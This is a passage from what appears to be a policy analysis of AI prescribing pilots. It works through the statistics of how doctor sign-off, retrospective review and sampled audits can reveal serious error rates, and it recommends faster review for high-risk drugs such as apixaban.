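Sign-off in these pilots can expose common faults, such as misread labels or a broken connection to the pharmacy, but it can't show that serious errors are rare. A system that makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 cases, on average, has about a 37% chance of making none in 100 cases and about an 8% chance of making none in 250.

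Doctronic's evidence is also spread thinly. Its pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average roughly one per drug, though some common drugs will have many and others probably none. After 1,250 patients, the average is still only about seven. Nolla's pilot is smaller but covers only eight drugs, so 500 patients would average about 63 per drug. Its weaker overall limit is also easier to accept, because a wrong acne cream usually causes skin irritation rather than the deaths a wrong blood thinner can cause.

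Full retrospective review provides most of the statistical evidence in each plan, but at that stage doctors no longer check decisions before they take effect. Nolla's patients might use the wrong cream for a week before a doctor reads the decision, which is usually tolerable. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for the review, and state officials have written only that it must happen soon after the prescription. For apixaban, the state should require a review within hours or keep requiring a doctor to sign off beforehand.

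Sampling can then show, though slowly, whether performance has become much worse. Suppose Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month in Phase 3, with serious errors in 0.5% of them, or five a month. By the formula given earlier, physicians who recognized every error they saw would find the first after an average of two months with a 10% sample, or four months with a 5% sample. If they recognized only 40% of the errors they saw, it would take an average of five months with the 10% sample and ten with the 5% sample. About 50 serious errors would have occurred in those ten months.
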